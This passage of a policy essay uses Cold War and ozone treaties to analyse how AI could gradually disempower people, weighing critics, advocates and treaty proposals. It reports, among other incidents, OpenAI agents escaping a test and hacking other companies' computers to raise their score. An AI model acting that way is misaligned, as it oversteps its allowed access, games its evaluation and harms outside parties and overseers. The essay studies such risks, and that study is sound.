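Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can spread harm to one another as well as correct one another. A healthy government might correct an economy that no longer served people, and voters might correct the government. But tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. A company that grew rich by replacing workers with AI could likewise lobby for rules that let it replace more.

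Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend for money on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from two economists for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour:

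(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and capital's share is 40%, the government can raise at most 37.5% of national income. If capital's share rises to 90%, the maximum falls to about 9%.

Governments would feel this loss before they became independent of workers. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), more automation of public services strains the budgets of all but two European Union countries, because those countries tax labour more heavily than capital. For a time, finance ministries would therefore have good reason to care whether people had jobs. Irwin and colleagues want governments to start taxing the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could pay for schools and hospitals, but it would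 also give governments the kind of income that makes rentier states less dependent on their people.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated these feedback loops with a set of linked equations. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a procedure for contesting AI decisions. Elections continued throughout. The time spans come from the model's assumptions, not observations, so they are not a forecast.

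### Boycotts, strikes, votes and warnings

A boycott loses force as people become a smaller part of demand. If a tenth of consumers stop buying from a company that makes 70% of its sales to people, it loses 7% of its sales. If people account for only 5% of sales, and machines or other companies buy the rest, it loses 0.5%. A campaign like the one against CFC sprays might still work on deodorant makers, because they would still have to please human customers, but it would not work on a company that sold coolant only to automated factories.

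No strike decided any of the three treaties, but the ability to refuse work gives people some influence over everything else. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees with the paper's conclusion but puts less weight on taxes. He thinks ordinary people have influence mainly because they can rebel and because those in charge know they ultimately need people to do the work. Skilled workers can still use this influence. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI, and won protective rules. A union can win such terms only while the employer would lose something without its members.

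People could still vote but have less influence over policy. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. When President Ronald Reagan settled the American position on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, he chose among options that his officials had written. If AI systems wrote the options and other AI systems checked them, voters could elect a new president who would get the same advice. People could start to lose influence to AI systems while they still hold their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, argues that workers with AI assistants may produce work that departs from human values and still outcompete people working without AI.

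AI systems might discover a danger like CFCs faster than F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina did, and monitor the atmosphere more closely afterwards. But Rowland chose to ask what became of the gases, and then spent years telling the public what they had found. A company that owned the research systems could decide what they investigated and what it published. Officials with their own AI scientists would also have less need to listen to outside scientists, who would lose the access that their expertise once gave them.

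Lawsuits would also become harder if AI systems wrote laws that only other AI systems could understand, because advocates, unlike the lawyers who sued the EPA in 1984, would be relying on laws they couldn't read.

### When the weight falls

In the earlier model, these losses reduce the weight, w. With two rivals, a harm of 6 and a substitute that costs 2, each rival adopts the substitute without a treaty when w is 0.5. When w is 0.3, they need a treaty, and when w is 0.1, even a treaty is not worth signing, although the science and the substitute have not changed.

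If the weight is zero, nobody pays extra for a substitute, but a substitute that saves money can still spread, as propane did in spray cans.

Decision makers would still count damage to their own machines. If m is the damage that each rival's activity does to each side's machines, a treaty is worthwhile when n × (w × h + m) is greater than c. If decision makers give no weight to harm to people (w = 0), a treaty is worthwhile only if the activity does enough damage to machines. With two rivals and c = 2, m must be more than 1.

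### What machines need protected

There is no evidence on what an AI-dominated order would protect. This comparison is reasoned from physics and the terms of the treaties, and it assumes that decision makers give people no weight and do not need crops or other living things.

Ultraviolet light damages DNA. It also makes outdoor plastics brittle, but a coating or metal case can prevent that. Strontium-90 is dangerous mainly because the body builds it into bone. Strong radiation can disrupt computer chips, but the small amounts of strontium-90 that reached children through milk would hardly affect a computer. A nuclear explosion in space, by contrast, harms machines more than people. The Starfish Prime test damaged satellites but exposed people on the ground to little radiation.

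| Provision | Main benefit to people | Reason to keep it if people count for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty: no military bases, open inspection | Less risk of war | Strong while rival powers remain, since each wants the other's weapons kept out |
| Antarctic Treaty: freeze on territorial claims | Fewer disputes | Moderate, until the land becomes valuable |
| Antarctic Treaty: no nuclear explosions or radioactive waste | No fallout in nearby countries | Weak, apart from protecting equipment in Antarctica |
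| Later Antarctic rules on wildlife and mining | An undamaged continent | None for wildlife; for mining, only while minerals are not worth extracting |
| Test ban: outer space | Working satellites | Strong |
| Test ban: atmosphere | No fallout in food | Weak near the ground, stronger at heights where an explosion can disrupt power grids |
| Test ban: under water | Cleaner seas and fish | Weak, apart from protecting ships and cables |
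| Montreal Protocol: limits on CFCs | Less skin cancer, healthier crops | Weak, mostly because CFCs also warm the climate |
| Montreal Protocol: limits on HFCs | Less warming | Some, because heat makes computers harder to cool and floods damage equipment |
| Montreal Protocol: fund for poorer countries | Affordable substitutes | Almost none |

The military parts of the Antarctic Treaty are the least vulnerable because they never depended much on concern for people or nature. The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs look the most vulnerable, although industry has already switched to other chemicals. Some Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 in the 2010s even though the protocol was in force.

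Restraint could also mean giving up more, because builders of computing centres might want Antarctica's cold and manufacturers might want its minerals. But indifference to people could help some animals. Krill fleets sell mostly to fish farms, which sell to people, so if people had less to spend, more krill might be left for penguins.

Kulveit and colleagues quote a much more pessimistic view from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. Critch describes automated industries that together can sustain an economy without people, and he estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control and then dies out. He suggests pollution as one possible cause of extinction. This is his personal estimate, and the history of the three treaties can't confirm it.

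### Would AI systems care about people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson argues that developers may succeed in building AI systems that want what people want. Human officials can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that are better on all three. Leaders would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them of a coming disaster. In the model, a system that counted harm to people in full would have a weight of 1, probably higher than that of any government in the treaty negotiations.

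The history of ozone policy partly supports this objection. In the early 1980s the EPA had a legal duty to protect the ozone layer but did little until campaigners sued. An AI administrator that carried out the law might have acted sooner.

One of the paper's authors, replying beneath Davidson's notes, asks whose wishes the systems would follow. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, elected leaders could end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. Davidson answers that officials would foresee this and change the systems' goals, and that a system loyal to the state should pursue the state's stated purposes, including protecting its people.

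Mowshowitz thinks the problem remains even if every system obeys its owner. He expects owners who let an AI system pursue a goal freely to outcompete those who stop to supervise it, so owners will supervise less and less. This is plausible in fast-moving markets but less obvious for a slow decision such as whether to ratify a treaty, where a few weeks of human deliberation would be only a small disadvantage.

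### Would owners, voters and protesters keep control?

Davidson also doubts that people would lose their wealth. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and land, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax anything above that. A government could even give everyone a stake in the market and let them spend only the income from it. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power after developers have solved technical alignment.

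The paper's defenders reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry, and nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position if AI systems ran the economy. They also point out that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered what happened to him.

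Most people would lose their means of pressure whether machines or a few owners ended up in charge, so the difference may matter less to a campaigner than it seems. But owners can still listen to campaigners. The magazine editor Norman Cousins helped advance the test ban by winning the trust of two men, Kennedy and Khrushchev.

People may also resist long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the 2025 paper for describing only the feedback that makes matters worse. Workers and voters notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and the professionals whose jobs AI threatens today may be better organisers. Countries also differ, so the European Union might protect workers whom the United States would not. This is a serious gap in the paper, since people organised against fallout and CFC sprays.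 But Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance also has to come while employers and armies still need people, and in the ozone case public attention faded for years before the problem was solved.

The economist Tyler Cowen rejects more of the argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He writes that any lone person would be helpless if the rest of society united against him, but that this hardly ever happens. He sees no reason to expect Chinese and American AI systems to unite against humanity, and predicts lasting checks and balances. Mowshowitz rightly answers that the paper does not assume any such alliance. It describes separate companies and governments that each replace people for their own reasons. Cowen also disputes the assumption that people will lose their work.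 According to Fortune (2026), he predicted at a conference that year that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. If he is right, strikes and income taxes will keep much of their force.

### Rulers who breathe the same air

Whoever owns the AI systems will presumably still be physically vulnerable to environmental damage. A ruler who fears skin cancer has a reason to protect the ozone layer even if he cares about nobody else.

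The EPA's estimates from the 1980s roughly suggest that American leaders had reason to cut CFCs without a treaty if they counted more than about 1.5% of the harm, and to join a treaty if they counted more than about 0.6%. If the harm fell evenly, leaders who counted only the richest 1% of the population would join a treaty but would not act without one. If they counted only one person in a thousand, they would do neither.

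A small elite could also protect itself without protecting everyone else. Donald Hodel's proposal of hats and sunglasses would not have worked for a whole country, but something like it would be fairly practical for a few thousand rulers with indoor farms and filtered air. Shared exposure is a better safeguard when the harm is hard to escape or when rulers still depend on the natural world for food.

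Davidson points out that coordination would be easier with few rulers. The leaders of a handful of states and AI companies would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a cheat later, and AI could help them find terms. One of Davidson's co-authors replies that rivals often fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and that the race to build AI is already "burning the commons every day". The test ban fits both points, since three governments concluded it in a few weeks in 1963, but only after years of argument over a handful of inspections.

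### Would wealth make protection cheap?

An automated economy could be so rich that protecting the air would cost it almost nothing. Davidson argues that keeping everyone now alive in comfort would take a tiny part of its resources. In the model, if wealth lowers the cost of the substitute from 2 to 0.06, a treaty between two rivals is worth signing at any weight on the harm above 0.005, so decision makers who counted 1% of the harm would be willing to pay. This objection is powerful because people would need only a little goodwill from whoever was in charge.

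Low cost does not guarantee protection, and it makes no difference to decision-makers who give no weight to what is being protected. Chemical factories can keep feedstock leaks low, for example, but many have little reason to do so because the Montreal Protocol sets no limit on them. A much larger economy might also do much more damage, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. One reply to Davidson adds that rich owners might prefer to spend their resources on something other than human beings as they are now.

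The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to give their citizens a fairly high standard of living but little political power. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that most citizens of rentier states such as these live in abject poverty. The two cases suggest that rulers who do not depend on their people's taxes may still provide for them, but people with little political power have few ways to object if the rulers stop.

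### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Economists can measure whether labour's share of income and households' share of total spending fall. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex legislation becomes. Researchers could compare whether governments that rely heavily on AI advice respond less to public opinion than similar governments that don't. They could also test whether AI advisers warn their users about unwelcome long-term dangers, which much of Davidson's case depends on.

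No study from 2026 has tested the argument as a whole. Irwin and colleagues cite research in which job prospects worsened for young workers in occupations exposed to AI but not for experienced ones. That bears on the first step, the replacement of workers, but has little bearing on votes or treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step needs its own evidence. Handing decisions to AI does not necessarily make people permanently powerless, because they may still have the right to overrule the systems, ways to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

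Other disagreements are about values or definitions. Davidson would be content for people to make almost none of the decisions if the decisions were good for them, while Kulveit and colleagues would count the loss of control as a harm in itself. The two sides also use "aligned" differently. One member of Kulveit's group calls an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. By that definition, an aligned system could still help its developer damage the ozone layer.

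## Who could speak for human needs in an AI-dominated order

If governments and companies no longer needed most people's work or taxes, people would depend more on others to speak for them. Some possible advocates are already active, including employees of AI companies and the outside evaluators who inspect those companies. AI systems might also act as advocates. Any of these advocates would need a source of power that remained when other people lost theirs.

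### Company staff and independent scientists

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

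These employees are close to being an epistemic community. They work for rival companies, share a diagnosis and want the same policy. But their employers are the companies that would have to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

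Judging by the dates, the letter probably did not change the executives' minds. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies, which shook Altman enough that OpenAI paused its own training.

The evidence that staff influenced narrower decisions is better. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards supporting some of it, including a California auditing bill. OpenAI attributes its positions to the speed of technical progress, and a growing political backlash gave it another reason to change.

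Companies listen to these people because they are hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers united* cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a leading AI model, though the number has since grown. Even so, staff have often lost. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2019 after employees objected, and Palantir took it over. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 signed a letter against classified military work, but Google made the deal anyway. Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain then voted to unionise. They are considering "research strikes", in which they would withhold any work that significantly improved the company's main products.

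An employer can silence employees by firing them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge a dispute about confidential information, so a company could fire a critic for speaking out and claim it was for mishandling information.

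Automation could weaken all of them at once. Lovely argues that if AI takes over AI research, the researchers will lose their leverage first and everyone else later. Some researchers already worry about this, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The essay *AI safety has 12 months left* explains that a threat to leave works only if leaving creates a problem the company cannot solve another way. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Canadian MPs that when he asked engineers what they would do once they had no jobs, some looked forward to a holiday (openparliament.ca).

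Scientists outside the AI companies could speak with less risk of being fired. F. Sherwood Rowland could campaign against CFCs partly because he worked for a university rather than a CFC manufacturer. But AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build.

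### The public

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it plausible that the public in the United States and Britain would support limits on AI development, though there is little survey data for most other countries. Curi reports that as the political backlash against AI grew, companies came to see some regulation as inevitable and tried to shape the rules in their favour instead of simply resisting them. The public may therefore have more influence over whether rules exist than over what they require.

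Local opponents of data centres were among the early leaders of the campaign to slow AI, according to Axios. They object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. As with fallout, the harm reaches people where they live, which gives them a reason to organise. But a company can build in another town, and a local ban gives nobody a say in what AI systems do elsewhere.

AI could also change what the public wants. A company or government could use chatbots to argue its case to millions of people, openly or by slipping its views into unrelated conversations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among the dangerous abilities that some treaty proposals would have developers test for.

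People can at least recognise open persuasion and look for the other side. Campaigners can use it too, and it might help large, scattered groups overcome the free-rider problem that Mancur Olson described, because a group with few volunteers could use AI to hold a million conversations. But the group would need money to run them and permission from whoever owned the AI system.

### Evaluators inside the companies

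In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They would report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic committed to this at once, and the essay gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as an example of a suitable evaluator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

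Evaluators inside a company can see things that outsiders cannot, such as how it trains a model before anyone else can use it. But the company will want to keep some of this out of their published reports, especially anything that could help other developers speed up.

The worry about publishing a faster method is legitimate, since doing so could make the race worse. But if a company can redact the evidence, outsiders must take the evaluators' word for any conclusion that rests on it. The scientists who detected illegal CFC-11 measured the air outside the factories, so no factory owner could redact their readings.

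The evaluators also can inspect only the companies that invite them. Under the Antarctic Treaty, a government may inspect another's station even if the hosts disliked its previous findings. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would close part of this gap by requiring every leading AI company to admit evaluators and letting the government block dangerous models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected to the first essay on the grounds that the industry should not police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf's objection is a reason for a legislature to write the rules, but not a reason to reject the inspectors.

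### AI systems as monitors and advocates

AI systems could make good monitors. In 1983 satellite readings of the ozone hole waited about nine months for processing, and an AI system could have checked them within hours. It could also continuously compare countries' reported emissions with measurements of the air. However, it could not make up for a missing station, and the readings that South Pole operators took at the wrong wavelengths might have misled it for a while.

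Whether an AI system would also press for people to be heard depends partly on what its developer tells it to value. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, generally has them follow developers' and users' instructions within limits that OpenAI sets. Such a system would therefore help a campaigner write a petition against a chemical company, and would also help the company write its reply. In the earlier model, the system mostly takes on its user's weight, w, with some allowance for harm to others.

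The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 goes further in one respect by requiring Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic reasons that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part. But the constitution also requires Claude, for now, to all but rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. Claude might refuse to help a factory hide a leak, but it should not alert the regulator on its own initiative. This caution is sensible because a mistaken accusation could do serious harm, but it means that a human has to raise the alarm.

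A written value may also fail to control what a system does. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of AI agents share a simulated fishery, pasture or polluted river. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents often failed to work out the long-term effects of their actions, and they did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Those models are more than two years old, and newer ones plan much better.

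Better planning does not guarantee more care for others, as the OpenAI incident of July 2026 showed. Amodei writes in his September essay that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They attacked other companies' computers to get a higher score in a test. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he also says that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. Such systems may become good advocates, but nobody should yet rely on them to protect people whom their instructions do not mention.

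### An AI representative for each person

Another possibility is to give everyone a personal AI system that looks after their interests. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues recommended developing such delegates. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an essay from the same group, argues that they would help but not be enough.

Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. A big company can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but those lawyers are human, so one clever opponent has a chance against them. A person using a cheap AI model against a company's most expensive one would probably lose every time. The essay also suggests that AI suits organisations better than individuals. A company now has to spread its thinking across thousands of employees who misunderstand one another, whereas its AI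 systems could share information and work towards a single goal.

Millions of personal representatives, by contrast, would want different things and might struggle to act together. One reader replies that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate far better than people do. That is plausible for a harm such as ozone loss. Few people will lobby over a slightly higher risk of skin cancer, but their AI representatives could do it with little effort. It is less plausible where people's interests conflict, for example over who should pay.

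Another reader proposes that the government give each citizen an equally powerful representative, and that all of them debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. The essay similarly concludes that people would also need a state committed to their power. But the state would have to make that commitment as it came to need its citizens less. There is little evidence about how a weak AI negotiator fares against a strong one. The group tried to study this but had to cut the work almost to nothing for lack of money.

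### A guardian with a legal mandate

Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who speaks for people not yet born. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider future generations. The commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their decisions and publishes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why.

The best-known test was a planned motorway around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it. A planning inspector recommended building it, but the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, refused in June 2019. He cited the cost and said he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had. This looks like the rise in w that an advocate hopes for, but the cost might have stopped the road anyway.

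The commissioner cannot overrule anyone, and is appointed and funded by the ministers whose decisions she or he criticises. A legislature can also abolish such an office. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006.

A legal guardian still has one advantage over a mass movement, which is that the job continues after the public loses interest. The law that let campaigners sue the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 had the same advantage. In an AI-dominated order, a guardian could defend people who could no longer threaten a strike or boycott. But the guardian's power would depend entirely on the state's willingness to obey its own laws.

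### What could replace the race

Advocates of the successful treaties seldom had to persuade governments or companies to give up much. Weapons laboratories could keep working by testing underground, and DuPont could sell new refrigerants. AI companies want revenue, governments want military strength, and both are afraid of falling behind. No existing substitute for building more capable AI would meet all of these aims.

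Companies could sell the models they already have while delaying the next ones, and specialised systems could provide some of the medical benefits. This would protect part of their income, but not their competitive position if a rival kept developing new models. Investors also expect growth, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to hopes for AI.

The proposal most like underground testing is a waiting period. Amodei's November essay suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, though customers could use it in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, likes the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five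 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If it kept to this throughout, Lifland expects delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

These are uncertain forecasts from a model, but in them restraint that requires little sacrifice achieves far less than its supporters want. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Finke uses an estimate that puts the United States only about seven months ahead of China. Unless export controls widen that lead, the United States could not delay by even one year on its own without falling behind.

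A small change to the earlier model, again with invented numbers, shows why an agreement could still be attractive. When either of two rivals holds back, it spares each population a harm of 6, of which decision makers count half. Holding back delays benefits worth 4, and a rival that holds back alone also loses ground worth 6 to its competitor.

- Acting alone, a rival gains 3 and loses 10.
- If both hold back, neither loses ground, so each gains 6 and loses 4.
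- If one secretly carries on, it ends up 9 ahead and the honest rival ends up 7 behind.

Most of the loss from holding back therefore disappears when everyone holds back, but the temptation to cheat is strong. If checking lowers each side's payoff by 3, the agreement is no longer worth making. An easy way to check on rivals could matter as much for AI as a new refrigerant did for the ozone layer.

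The closest equivalent of a substitute refrigerant would be an AI system that was just as useful but reliably safe. Amodei believes companies can build one, while Lifland doubts that anyone will know how within a year or two. Such a system might still leave gradual disempowerment unsolved, much as HFCs spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate. Even a perfectly obedient AI system could take over the work that gives people their influence.

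### Treaty proposals and their precedents

Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for an AI treaty usually set a threshold for how much computation a developer may use to train a model before stricter rules apply. The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Inspectors can monitor computation more easily than a model's abilities because it requires large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make.

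Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which developers above a computation threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would carry out the audits and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable. Members would need to revise the threshold often, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten their limits by vote, and members of an AI treaty would probably need a similar power, but would have to use it much faster.

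A limit on computation might turn out more like the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It would restrict the part of the race that outsiders can see, but Finke points out that better data and methods would still allow progress below the limit.

Finke studied agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone to work out how an AI treaty should end. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. This hardly mattered for CFCs, because nobody needed them again once substitutes existed, but governments that limit AI will want its benefits later. Finke therefore recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would decide what conditions would make further development safe. A country could withdraw in an emergency on four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a large data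 centre.

In Finke's scenario, members keep their promises mainly to protect their reputations. Barrett's work on treaties gives reason to doubt that this would be enough, because a country that believed it could win the race might accept some damage to its reputation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a proposal with a stronger incentive, "Chips for Peace", whose members would together restrict supplies of essential inputs, such as advanced chips, to countries that stayed out. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with outsiders, though it would work only while the members controlled the supply.

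Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. If the same holds for AI, China is unlikely to accept a treaty that freezes an American lead.

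Actual diplomacy has produced much less. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move in his November essay.

### The case against the precedents

Critics of the nuclear comparison, whose objections Hatz collects, point out that a bomb is one kind of weapon while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) object to such comparisons more generally. They argue that rules borrowed from nuclear plants or medicines assume inspectors can specify the risks beforehand, which is difficult for systems that adapt and interact. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, governments and businesses.

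Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, because it can show why an old policy would fail for AI. This is fair, as long as nobody treats the success of an old treaty as evidence that a new one will work. The critics' point that AI has uses throughout the economy is also the most serious one for the ozone comparison. Refrigerators could still work without CFCs, but many uses of AI depend on the general ability that governments would be trying to restrict.

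The treaty proposals also leave out much of what people might need an advocate for. Scholefield and colleagues set aside effects on jobs and inequality because the proposals they review do not directly apply to those effects. Rival powers could therefore agree on and keep a treaty that prevented an AI catastrophe while most people lost their influence over jobs and inequality.
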